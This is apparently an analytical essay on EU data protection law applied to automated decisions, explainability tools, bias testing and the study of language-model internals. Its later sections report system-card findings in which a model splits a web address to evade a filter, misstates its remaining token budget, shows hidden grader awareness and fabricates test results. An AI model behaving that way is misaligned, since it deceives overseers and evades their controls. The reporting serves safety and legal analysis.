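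The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court found enough to make real human involvement plausible. Uber described the same two-stage procedure for all four drivers, so the result depended on what Uber could prove about each decision. Uber's privacy notice did not help its case, since it listed the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making.

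A company that wants to prove its reviews are real needs records of how they work in practice. The easiest thing to check is the reviewers' authority, which includes whether they can clear a driver without asking a manager and whether those who often do so get into trouble for missing their targets. A second reviewer adds little if she sees the first one's conclusion and tends to follow it.

Time per case is also informative. A reviewer who closes 240 cases in an eight-hour day spends two minutes on each, on average. That may be enough to recognise a duplicate account, but it is too little time to call a driver and find out whether a road was closed.

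The override rate, which is how often reviewers reject the software's suggestion, is harder to interpret. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers and reviewers clear 10 of them, an override rate of 1%. Either the software is very accurate or the reviewers approve almost anything it suggests. To find out, the company could thoroughly reinvestigate a random 100 of the flagged drivers. If 20 of those flags are wrong, roughly 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, and the reviewers caught at most one error in twenty. If one of the 100 is wrong, an override rate of 1% is about what good reviewers would produce. A regulator should therefore ask for an estimate of the software's errors along with the override rate.

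Reviewers also need an explanation of the software's output. Someone who sees only a fraud score of 87 out of 100 has no grounds for disagreeing with it. Rule-based software can show which rule a driver broke. With a neural network, the company could give the reviewer feature attributions, but these might not show whether the driver's behaviour had an innocent cause, so she would still need the trip records. The GDPR does not explicitly require that reviewers receive an explanation of the model, but it's hard to see how they could meet the test of competence without knowing something about why the model flagged the driver.

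The AP has been working on more detailed guidance. Rijo reports that it opened a consultation on meaningful human intervention in March 2025 and another on the right to an explanation in April 2026.

### What a suspected cheat may learn

On the same day in April 2023, the Amsterdam court also ruled on requests for data and explanations by other Uber drivers and by drivers for Ola, a competing ride service. Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for each driver and used it when allocating work. Two years earlier, the district court had ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe that order as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

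According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the appeal court required the companies to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each at an "aggregate level", meaning in general rather than for the individual driver. The information also had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. For Ola, this included meaningful information about how it used the fraud probability scores. The two requirements are in some tension, because a driver can know the general weights without knowing which trips made her look suspicious. Since the EU court's 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet, a company has to explain the procedure it actually applied to the driver's data.

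Uber objected that people could use information about its fraud checks to get around them, and that competitors could exploit it. The court rejected this on two grounds. According to BDK Advokati, the court read the GDPR's exception for other people's rights as limiting only the right to a copy of one's data, not the right to information about automated decision-making. Metikoš reports that the court also found it neither proportionate nor necessary to withhold everything, because the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information.

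The court could accept that some disclosures help cheats. For example, a company might suspend any driver if more than 20% of her last 40 trips were at least 30% longer than the suggested route. Its software would suspend a driver with nine such trips, or 22.5%. If the company identified the nine trips and told her they were too long, she could reply that a bridge was closed that week. A cheat who received the same explanation would learn that the company checks for detours, which he had probably guessed.

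The thresholds would be far more useful than the list of trips to a driver who wants to defraud passengers. If he knew them, he could take eight long detours in every 40 trips, or make every trip 29% longer, and never trigger a suspension. A counterfactual explanation such as "with one fewer long trip, you would have kept your account" would reveal one of these limits. Counterfactuals were the most helpful explanation for a refused credit applicant, but here they would also be the most helpful to a dishonest driver. Preventing fraud is therefore a good reason for Uber to withhold the exact thresholds, but not the list of trips. As with a credit agency's trade secrets, the authority or court would decide whether the driver may see the thresholds.

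The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order in the case of two drivers. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported the penalty in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

The court also held that Article 15 requires an explanation of the logic only for decisions that fall under Article 22. The driver whom Uber had interviewed therefore had no right to one, even though the fraud software had started the process that led to him losing his account. Metikoš, like Edwards and Veale, thinks the article can also be read more broadly, as the Austrian authority did in 2020. He argues that people need an explanation whenever an algorithm plays a crucial part in a human decision.

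The EU court's later SCHUFA judgment may have narrowed this gap. A driver could argue that a fraud score is itself an automated decision when reviewers rely heavily on it, as a credit score is when a lender relies heavily on it. The argument might fail because SCHUFA concerned a score that one company supplied to another.

### Whether a protective purpose makes a difference

Neither the AP nor the Amsterdam court treated fraud detection as exempt from Article 22. Whether the article covers a decision depends on what the system does to the person, regardless of the intentions behind it.

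Detecting a danger and acting on it can therefore have different legal consequences for people who build safety systems. The compliance training company VinciWorks contrasts an algorithm that flags someone for a person to investigate with one that decides the outcome itself. Article 22 applies only to the second, and only if the effect is significant. It could therefore apply to an AI developer whose software bans users automatically. The developer can also reduce the effect of an automated decision. If Uber's software had left the account open and held back only the disputed fare until someone checked the trip, the driver could have kept working, and the effect would have been much less likely to count as significant.

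The purpose does matter for the three exceptions in Article 22(2): contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

A platform would probably try the contract exception first. WageIndicator's summary of the Ola case quotes a privacy policy that limits automated decision-making to what is necessary to provide services or perform a contract. But under WP251 a decision is not "necessary" if the company could achieve the same goal in an effective and less intrusive way. Uber's figure of 126 drivers supports the argument that the fine is too high, but it also weakens any claim of necessity, because it works out at about ten deactivations a month across Europe, which a small team could have reviewed in advance. This objection would be weaker if the software had flagged many more drivers than it deactivated.

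The argument is stronger for suspected fraud, because a dishonest driver can keep overcharging passengers while the case waits for a reviewer. An automatic block that lasts a few hours until someone reviews it might well be necessary, but one that lasts until the driver manages to reach a person is much harder to justify. Even if the exception applies, the driver can contest the block and have a human review it.

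The second exception requires an EU or national law that authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Recital 71 mentions monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion, and ensuring the security and reliability of a service, as possible purposes of such a law. This is the best evidence that fraud checks are not automatically exempt, because the legislators considered protective systems and still expected a law to authorise them. A company's own fraud policy is not enough. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive is stricter for people who work through apps like Uber's, since it requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate their accounts.

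Explicit consent is a poor justification for automatic suspensions. Consent must be freely given, and a driver who depends on the app for her income can hardly refuse. If drivers could freely refuse, fraudulent drivers could too, and the fraud check would stop working.

These exceptions leave some room for fast automatic protection, particularly short emergency measures. The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22, but the AP judged Uber under the existing text.

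### Automated recruitment in 2027

The EDPB has chosen automated recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. In these yearly actions, participating national authorities examine the same topic and then compare their findings.

Uber's suspensions raise questions about human involvement and necessity that also apply to recruitment, one of Recital 71's two examples of a significant decision. WP251 accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, so the contract exception could cover this use.

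Suppose software rejects 9,500 of 10,000 job applicants and a recruiter carefully interviews some of the remaining 500. She is meaningfully involved in choosing whom to hire, but she never sees the 9,500, so their rejections are solely automated. Unless the employer checks some of those rejections, nobody will notice if the software turned down good candidates for bad reasons.

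## The EU supervisor's guidance on understanding and debugging AI systems

An employer that checks whether its software rejected good candidates is debugging the software, even if no candidate has asked for an explanation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions and agencies, treats this kind of work as part of data protection. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (11 November 2025) calls interpretability and explainability "prerequisites" for meeting institutions' data protection obligations when they buy, build or use AI.

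### Understanding a system and informing people about it

The EDPS uses the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" to describe how well the controller understands its own system. It uses "transparency" for the controller's duty to give people meaningful information, such as the explanation CK wanted from Dun & Bradstreet. An agency whose engineers know exactly how a model works still breaches that duty if it tells applicants nothing.

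The EDPS's example of an interpretable model is a formula for estimating property prices:

Price = 100,000 + 50 × square metres + 10,000 × rooms + 30,000 × postal code score

A home of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postal code score of 2 comes to 100,000 + 4,000 + 30,000 + 60,000 = 194,000. Anyone can follow this calculation and see that the weights are odd. An extra square metre adds only 50, so one step in the postal code score adds as much as 600 square metres. The EDPS does not comment on this, but it shows why interpretability helps with debugging. Before running any tests, a property expert could ask whether someone had mistyped a number, or whether the number of rooms had absorbed the effect of size. The expert might also question the use of the postal code, which the EDPS warns elsewhere can act as a proxy for household income.

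The other example is a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The network is too complex to interpret directly, so the EDPS suggests using LIME to produce a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the diagnosis. LIME makes altered copies of the X-ray by hiding different patches, then calculates a weight for each patch. If the patches with the largest weights lie over a hospital label in the corner, the engineers have found a fault.

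The EDPS slightly overstates the heatmap's value when it says that the map helps radiologists understand the model's reasoning. The map shows which parts of the image influenced the network's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the network detected an infection, or that it responded to a tube doctors had inserted during treatment.

This example also clears up an ambiguity in the guidance. The EDPS describes explainability both as part of the controller's own understanding and as a way of communicating decisions to "end users". Here the end user is the radiologist, who works for the hospital, which is the controller. The patient is the data subject, and what the hospital must tell the patient is a separate matter.

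For systems that nobody can interpret or explain, the EDPS lists three possible measures:

- documentation of the type of model and the reasons for choosing it, the source of the training data, the accuracy for different groups, possible biases, and the system's limitations
- "consideration" of explanation techniques such as LIME or SHAP
- statistical analysis of the system's outputs, with an explanation of the results if there is one

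These measures are modest for something the section's title calls a "sine qua non". An institution could take all three without learning how its neural network works inside. The EDPS also assigns this risk to product selection, testing and operation, but not to the initial phase, when developers choose the type of model and it is easiest to replace an opaque model with a simpler one. The guidance partly makes up for this in its section on algorithmic bias, which recommends interpretable models and suggests checking whether the problem needs machine learning at all.

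### Why debugging is a data protection matter

The EDPS bases its argument on duties that a controller has from the start, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. One of these is accountability, and an institution that doesn't know what drives its model's outputs will struggle to demonstrate that they are fair.

The EDPS reads the principle of fairness as requiring controllers to identify, measure and mitigate bias. It gives the example of COMPAS, software used in the US justice system to predict reoffending, which was biased against African American defendants. According to the EDPS, one cause was that the model wrongly assumed a linear relationship between some inputs and the prediction. Fixing that error required examining the model, because cleaning the training data would not have removed it.

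The principle of accuracy requires personal data to be correct, whereas engineers use "accuracy" for how often a model is right. The two are connected because a prediction about someone can be personal data. If a model is right about 95% of 10,000 people, it is wrong about 500, and an institution that records those predictions as facts holds inaccurate data. To correct the problem, the institution has to find the cause. For instance, a credit model trained in a stable economy might fail in a crisis because its inputs no longer resemble its training data.

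The impact assessment also depends on understanding the model. If an institution can't reduce the risks by reasonable means, the EDPS expects it to look for a different solution and to consult the EDPS in advance. Failure to understand a model could therefore stop a project before the model makes any decisions about people.

The argument supports testing a system more strongly than studying its internals. A controller can find many errors by comparing the system's outputs with what happened. It needs more understanding to decide how to fix them, because a high error rate for one group could come from a postcode, missing records or a badly chosen cut-off.

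An institution that buys an AI system depends on the provider for much of this. The EDPS recommends asking for test results and documentation on how the system reaches its conclusions, and warns that many providers may give only vague or limited information about their data. As the controller, the institution remains responsible even if the provider's answers are poor.

The guidance has limited legal force. It addresses only EU institutions, which have their own data protection law, Regulation 2018/1725. Its principles closely match the GDPR's, so a national authority could apply the same reasoning to a bank, but the guidance does not oblige it to. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, looks for a basis in the GDPR itself, using Article 25, which requires controllers to design their systems with data protection in mind. The EDPS also states that nobody should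 rely on its document as "a set of compliance guidelines". Whether an institution uses SHAP does not by itself determine whether it complies with the law.

The EDPS does not mention probes or any other method of studying a network's activations. It comes closest in a passage on erasing personal data, where it says it is impossible to identify which of a deep network's parameters represent one woman, Jane Doe. Finding one person's data differs from finding out whether a network represents a general concept, so this passage doesn't reject research on internal mechanisms. The EDPS also describes its list of measures as non-exhaustive, which leaves room for such research.

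### How reliable LIME and SHAP are

The EDPS has known that these tools have weaknesses since at least 2023, when its slides presented LIME and then described explanations of this kind as "not a silver bullet" (EDPS, 2023).

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, summarises two older findings. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can fool LIME and SHAP. Both tools test a model on artificial inputs, many of which combine characteristics that no real person has. The developer can build a system that detects such inputs and applies a harmless model to them, while applying a discriminatory model to real applicants. The explanation then mostly describes the harmless model. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that practitioners choose between them by improvised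 rules of thumb.

SHAP and LIME can disagree even when both are working correctly. SHAP calculates how much each input contributes to the gap between one person's score and the average, while LIME estimates how the score responds to small changes in that person's data. A very high income might account for most of a good score, even though earning slightly more or less would not change it.

Patel's own experiment tested how much the explanations depend on how the data is prepared. Patel trained a model on 32,561 records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then replaced the exact ages in new records with the midpoints of three, five or ten age bands. In one version, everyone aged 44 to 90 was recorded as 67. Patel used both tools to explain the predictions for the same 120 people, and repeated the explanations to measure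 how much they varied by chance.

SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than chance variation in all six main versions of the test, while LIME's did so in only two. But LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when Patel repeated the same explanation, so having fewer such changes does not make it the safer choice. Depending on the version, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP value for age even though the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed the same.

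The effect is smaller than these percentages suggest, because Patel counted a change as large if it exceeded 95% of the chance variation, which can still be a small number of points. The ranking of the inputs by importance hardly changed, so it is more dependable for debugging than the exact points. Patel also shows mathematically that SHAP gives the same answer here as it would for the original model with the altered ages, so SHAP was correctly describing different inputs. The experiment is good evidence that the size of an attribution depends on data preparation, but not that SHAP miscalculates, and it covers only one model and one altered input.

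*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also favours SHAP over LIME. In its bias test on synthetic data, SHAP gave more stable results. LIME also needed more computation than the faster versions of SHAP, which matters when an institution has to examine thousands of decisions.

A more basic problem is that an attribution may reveal very little about a complicated model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that attributions are informative only if the model is simple enough. You can't tell from the attribution itself whether the model is that simple.

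This can mislead. For example, a hypothetical benefits agency uses a model that flags a claim if the claimant has either a second bank account or a declared second income, but not both. Half of all claimants have a second account and half have a declared second income, independently of each other, so the model flags half of all claims. One claimant has a second account but no declared second income, so the model flags her.

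SHAP divides the 50 points between the average of 50% and her result of 100%. Whichever feature it adds first, the account or the missing income, leaves the average at 50%, and the second then adds all 50 points. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 25 points. Another claimant has both the account and the income, and the model does not flag her. By the same calculation, her account gets minus 25 points.

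The agency's staff might conclude from the first case that second accounts count against people, which is false for half the claimants. They might also expect the flagged woman's risk to fall by 25 points if she closed the account, but it would fall from 100% to zero. SHAP's calculations are correct, but two separate numbers can't express a rule that depends on how the two factors combine.

Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and told to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She assumes the advice will still hold two years later, when she has saved the money, and that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt. With a complicated model, either assumption can be wrong. They propose an "explanation card" that states which changes would invalidate the advice. For SHAP, the card would include several explanations to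 show how stable they are. This would make the provider, rather than the applicant, responsible for knowing the explanation's limits.

A controller debugging its own model can manage these weaknesses. Staff can treat an attribution as a lead, compute it several times, change the input in question and check whether the outputs change as expected. Manipulation is a greater danger for an institution that buys a model. Running LIME or SHAP itself does not protect it against the trick Slack and colleagues demonstrated, because the detector is inside the product. The EDPS's third measure, statistical analysis, is more useful here. A model whose discrimination LIME doesn't detect still discriminates against real applicants, and their results can expose it.

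### Testing for bias with sensitive data

To compare results between groups, the controller has to know who belongs to which group. Suppose a licensing agency uses a risk-scoring tool that wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 honest applicants (5%). It wrongly flags 360 of the 9,000 from the ethnic majority (4%) and 140 of the 1,000 from a minority (14%). Without data on ethnic origin, the agency sees only the overall rate of 5%. SHAP might show that postcodes affect the score, but not that they are associated with ethnic origin. The EDPS recommends asking providers for this comparison of false positive rates between groups.

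The GDPR generally prohibits processing special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a controller can test for bias against women or older people with an ordinary legal basis. For ethnic bias, the prohibition protects people's data but can also make discrimination against them harder to detect. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) examines this conflict and the exception that Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally provided.

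That exception let providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this was strictly necessary. It did not cover deployers or the developers of other systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 4a that would cover them too and lower the condition from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

The EDPB and the EDPS objected to parts of this in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith, they accepted that undetected bias can harm individuals and society, but insisted that exceptions to the ban on using sensitive data be narrow. They wanted lawmakers to restore the strict necessity standard, limit the permission to cases where bias poses a sufficiently serious risk, and give examples of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify it. They also asked for confirmation that data protection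 authorities would remain the main supervisors of this processing.

The adopted law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deletes Article 10(5) and inserts Article 4a. It extends the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, as the Commission wanted, but keeps the "strictly necessary" standard for everyone. Outside the existing permission for high-risk providers, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This condition narrows the permission, but the law does not add the separate test of seriousness that the authorities had requested. A recital includes one of the examples they wanted, tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

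Anyone who uses the permission must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the controller applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the controller documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
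- The controller deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The licensing agency could start by changing only the postcodes of synthetic applicants to see whether the postcode affects the score. This test would not show how many honest minority applicants the tool had wrongly flagged, because that depends on who actually applied. The agency might be able to work this out from anonymised records of scores, outcomes and ethnic origin, but someone would have to link each applicant's origin to her file before removing the names. That step is itself processing of sensitive data, and the agency would have to justify it as strictly necessary.

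The ban on sharing makes a tool harder to fix if the agency bought it. The agency can't send the provider the ethnic data that exposed the fault, so it would have to run the test itself and report only the overall error rates. The provider would then have to look for the cause without the records. The ban might also apply to an outside auditor, although the wording leaves some doubt about a company that works solely on the agency's instructions.

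Bias can return after the agency deletes its data on applicants' ethnic origin if the provider retrains the model or different people start applying. The agency would then need to collect the data again and justify doing so again. This is a drawback, but keeping the data permanently would be a greater danger to applicants if it leaked or someone misused it.

Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to test for bias, but data protection law may. Under its reading of fairness, the EDPS already expects EU institutions to identify and measure bias in systems that process personal data, and a national authority could interpret the GDPR in the same way. If it did, the licensing agency could not defend an untested tool by pointing out that Article 4a is optional.

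## Studying a language model's internals before release

AI developers also debug models before anyone relies on them, and the faults they look for don't have to concern any particular person. A safety team may want to know whether a language model deceives its users, pursues hidden aims, or behaves well only during tests. LIME and SHAP don't suit these questions well because they relate a model's inputs to its outputs, and the team wants to know what happens in between.

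The American developer Anthropic gives a detailed example in its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with the same weights but different safeguards. Some of the tests Anthropic ran before release examined the model's activations for signs of dishonesty, cheating and "evaluation awareness", its term for signs that the model is treating a situation as a test.

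### Splitting an activation into directions

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of thousands of activations, which researchers treat as a single object, *h*. One number from the list rarely means much by itself, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for separating the concepts. It approximates the list as

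h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that the SAE has learned. fᵢ is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. "Sparse" means that nearly all the fᵢ are zero, so only a few of the many thousands of directions are used for any one token.

During training, the SAE calculates the fᵢ, rebuilds *h* from them, and adjusts its directions to keep both the error and the total strength low. In a toy example with two numbers instead of thousands, *h* = (4, 5.1), b = (1, 1), and the SAE has directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Using A at strength 3 and B at strength 4.1 rebuilds *h* exactly, with a total strength of 7.1. Using only C at strength 5 gives (3, 4) + (1, 1) = (4, 5), which is off by 0.1 but takes less total strength. If the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 for each unit of strength, it is 0.71 for A and B together and 0.01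 + 0.5 = 0.51 for C, so the SAE uses C alone.

The directions have no labels at first. To label one, researchers run many texts through the model, collect the texts in which that direction is strongest, and look for what they have in common. If C is strongest in exam questions and job interviews, they might label it "someone is under assessment".

The label describes only a correlation, so researchers change the activations to test whether C affects what the model does. They switch C off by subtracting its contribution, (3, 4), which leaves (1, 1.1), and run the rest of the model from there. If the model then behaves differently, and switching off an unrelated direction has no such effect, C influences the behaviour.

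Anthropic mostly used two other tools, contrastive vectors and natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Researchers make a contrastive vector by hand. For example, they record the activations for a statement that the assistant is writing code, record them again for a version that mentions grading, and take the difference. This gives them a direction for grading, which they can use as a probe or switch off. An NLA represents activations in words instead of directions. One language model describes the activations in a short text, and another tries to rebuild them from that text alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

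### What Anthropic found and missed

Anthropic ran its probes on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Claude models sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and staff read the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never used the probe scores directly as a training signal.

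In several cases, the model's stated reasons did not match the NLA's description. In one test, the instructions forbade direct internet access. In its visible reasoning, the model described its next step as a check that the network was reachable, but the model then split the web address into fragments so that a filter would not recognise it. In the NLA's description, this was a trick to get past the filter. In another case, the model had to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after one search. The NLA's descriptions included references to running out of tokens, although 2.43 million remained.

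Anthropic also studied "grader awareness", meaning signs that the model is treating its work as something to be graded. It sampled 50 tokens from each coding transcript, had the NLA describe the activations, and had Claude judge the descriptions. In the coding tasks where Anthropic thought the model was most likely to exploit a grader, about 24% of training episodes showed unspoken grader awareness, with 6% rated as exploitative, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026). The rate rose during training and was low in transcripts of real use inside the company.

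Switching off the grading directions made the model less likely to hedge over minor decisions, point out its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. It also lowered the model's reward in training. This is better evidence than the NLA's descriptions, because it shows that the directions affected behaviour. The effects were mostly on presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

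The examination had several limitations. SAEs did not detect grader awareness, and Anthropic suspects that they had no suitable direction for it or that its labelling method missed the direction. NLAs can invent details, so Anthropic does not treat their descriptions as reliable accounts of the model's thoughts. Its three measures of evaluation awareness (probes, NLA descriptions, and asking the model how likely it was that the conversation was a test) agreed only weakly. Anthropic also did not strengthen the grading directions to see whether the model would cheat more, which would have tested the more serious worry directly. The work on grader awareness used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

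Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports similar findings from an early snapshot. In one case, the model wrote that a game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had run nothing, and the NLA's description was that the results were fabricated. Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment. That may be right, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field still lacks agreed standards for judging whether its methods work. Outsiders therefore have little basis for checking such a conclusion.

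### Prompts and stored activations

None of this work needs to involve personal data. In most of Anthropic's audit conversations, another model invented the user, and an invented user is not a data subject. In one test of Mythos 5.1, for example, an invented user came to depend heavily on the model for emotional support over many simulated months. A real person in that position would probably have disclosed health data.

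Anthropic also used real transcripts of coding sessions inside the company, both for comparison and as the starting point for some tests. These transcripts can contain the names of the employee and her colleagues, and the employer can usually trace them to an account. They are therefore personal data, even if the researchers care only about the model. The GDPR would probably not cover an engineer's session in California, though, unless the work was part of a European office's activities.

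The activations are a harder case, because a list of numbers looks anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out how to decide. This draft, which was open for comment until 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), requires a positive answer to two questions before data count as personal:

- Do the data relate to a person, through their content, their purpose or their effect?
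- Can someone identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use?

Whether data counts as anonymous can depend on which organisation holds it. The chance of identifying someone from the data must be insignificant in practice, but it does not have to be zero.

Suppose a user writes that she has just received a cancer diagnosis at a particular hospital, and a researcher stores the activations for that sentence. An NLA might describe them as "a user disclosing a serious illness". NLAs make activations useful for safety research, but a description like this also makes it harder to argue that the activations contain no information about her.

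Identifying her is a separate step, which the developer can take by running its saved conversations through the model again and looking for matching activations. A match would lead back to her account. As long as the developer keeps those conversations, it should treat the activations as personal data. If it deletes the conversations and the account link, the activations may become anonymous, but the developer has to test this. Stored activations are nearly always unique to their text, so they fail the EDPB's criterion that no record should stand out. The developer must then analyse whether a record could be used to single out a person before it can decide whether the activations are anonymous.

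A contrastive vector that averages thousands of conversations is much safer, because any one person normally affects it too little for it to reveal anything about them. The same is usually true of a probe's weights.

### A direction that responds to a named person

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) slightly complicate the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that nobody can identify the parameters that represent Jane Doe. An SAE could find a direction in the model's activations that becomes strong whenever a text is about her, although this would not identify her parameters. Finding such a direction is most plausible for people who appear often in the training data.

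Suppose direction 4,017 responds to text about a mayor named Anna Keller. The researchers store the 50 texts in which the direction was strongest, and a language model labels it "Anna Keller, mayor, bribery case". Both the texts and the label are personal data. If the court acquitted her, the label may be inaccurate, and she could ask the developer to correct it. A more careful label, such as "texts about Anna Keller", would be just as useful to the researchers.

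It is less clear whether the numbers that make up the direction are personal data. On their own, they mean nothing to anyone without the model. But the developer has the model, the label and the texts, and under the EDPB's draft, data can relate to a person even if it takes extra processing to reveal the link. The developer would struggle to argue that the direction is anonymous when the developer itself holds it. It could more easily argue this about a direction labelled "politicians accused of corruption", even if Keller was in a few of the texts.

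Switching the direction off leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not delete her data, and the model may still produce the same facts in another way. A safety team should be cautious about offering this in response to an erasure request.

### Whether the weights are personal data

If a model's weights contain personal data, studying them counts as processing personal data even when every prompt is synthetic. The EDPB (2024) concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and called for anonymity to be assessed case by case.

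A model designed to supply personal data from its training cannot be anonymous. The EDPB's examples are a model that imitates one person's voice and one that uses its training data to answer questions about specific people. Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. The EDPB applies this test because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even though the model contains no ordinary records.

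Anyone who claims that a model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB expects authorities to look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used techniques that limit what a model can memorise, and how it tested the model against attacks. These attacks include attempts to work out whether a particular person was in the training data and attempts to make the model repeat its training texts word for word. A developer that cannot document effective measures may already be in breach of the accountability principle.

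Restricted access before release partly helps a developer show that a model is anonymous. According to the EDPB, an authority may reach a different conclusion about a model that only employees can use than about one that anyone can attack. But the assessment must also consider direct access to the model, which interpretability researchers have. They can read the model's activations and use tools to translate them into words. As those tools improve, a model once considered anonymous might no longer qualify. The same researchers are also well placed to find memorised data and help the developer remove it.

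The 2026 draft adds a useful test for borderline cases. If a model correctly states which town a little-known teacher lives in, the developer could compare it with a model trained on the same data minus everything about him. If the second model also names the town, perhaps because his surname is common there, the answer comes from general knowledge. If only the original model names it, the answer depends on his data and shows that the model is not anonymous. Retraining a large language model for each person would cost far too much. The draft also allows a cheaper but less conclusive approach, in which an organisation shows that an inference could have come from general knowledge.

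A general chatbot will struggle to pass this test. Anthropic trains Claude partly on publicly available text from the internet, which inevitably contains a lot of personal data, and people routinely ask chatbots about politicians and other public figures. It is debatable whether this means a chatbot is "designed" to provide personal data. Even if it isn't, it is hard to show that the likelihood is insignificant for every person in such a large collection. A prudent developer would assume that the weights of such a model contain personal data.

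This has limited importance for safety research, because the developer already needs a legal basis for holding and running the model. Examining it with synthetic prompts adds little risk for the people in the training data. The greater risks come from real conversations that a safety team adds to the examination.

### Legal basis, new purposes and synthetic tests

Legitimate interest is the most plausible legal basis for studying real conversations. The EDPB accepts in principle that developing a chatbot and improving threat detection in an information system can be legitimate interests. Looking for deception in a model before the public uses it is at least as strong an interest. The interest must be real and clearly stated. "AI safety" is too vague, but "checking whether the model behaves differently when its activations suggest it is being tested" would be specific enough to assess.

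The developer must also show that it needs the data, and it does not need the data if synthetic or anonymised data would work as well. Anthropic found that tests based on real sessions produced the least evaluation awareness. Wholly invented scenarios were easier to distinguish from real use, so good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how the model will behave after release. This is a reason to use some real material in research on evaluation awareness.

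Using real data reduced the problem but did not solve it. By two of the three measures, evaluation awareness was still markedly higher in tests based on real sessions than in genuine use. The sessions also came from inside the company, so the results do not show a need for customers' conversations. The argument does not apply to tests where realism is unimportant, such as whether a model can explain a dangerous chemical procedure.

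A developer can also keep the structure of a real session and replace the people in it. Realistic invented names work better than blanks, which may suggest to the model that it is being tested. For some of its tests, Anthropic reconstructed an interaction from a real session's content, and that step would have been a natural point to make such replacements. A team also need not store the activations for whole conversations, since Anthropic needed to sample only 300 tokens per transcript for a good estimate of evaluation awareness.

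The last part of the test weighs the developer's interest against people's rights. Employees may find it hard to refuse when their employer wants to use their sessions, and customers may not expect a researcher to read their chats. Clear notice, a short retention period and limited access help the developer's case. People can also object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

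Legitimate interest alone is not enough to process sensitive data. If a developer collects chats in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive parts, the ban on processing special categories of data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. The AI Act's new Article 4a permits the use of such data to detect and correct bias, but not to look for deception. A team that wants to use real conversations to look for deception has a strong reason to filter out information about health, religion and sexual orientation first, although filtering will miss some of it and also counts as processing.

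A developer that studies a model's activations on users' text may also be reusing personal data for a new purpose, because users provide the text to get answers. If the developer told users about safety research when it collected their text, that research is one of the original purposes. Otherwise, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the developer to assess whether the research is compatible with the original purpose, considering how closely the purposes are connected, what users could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, how the research might affect users, and what safeguards exist. The EDPB left the question of compatibility out of Opinion 28/2024.

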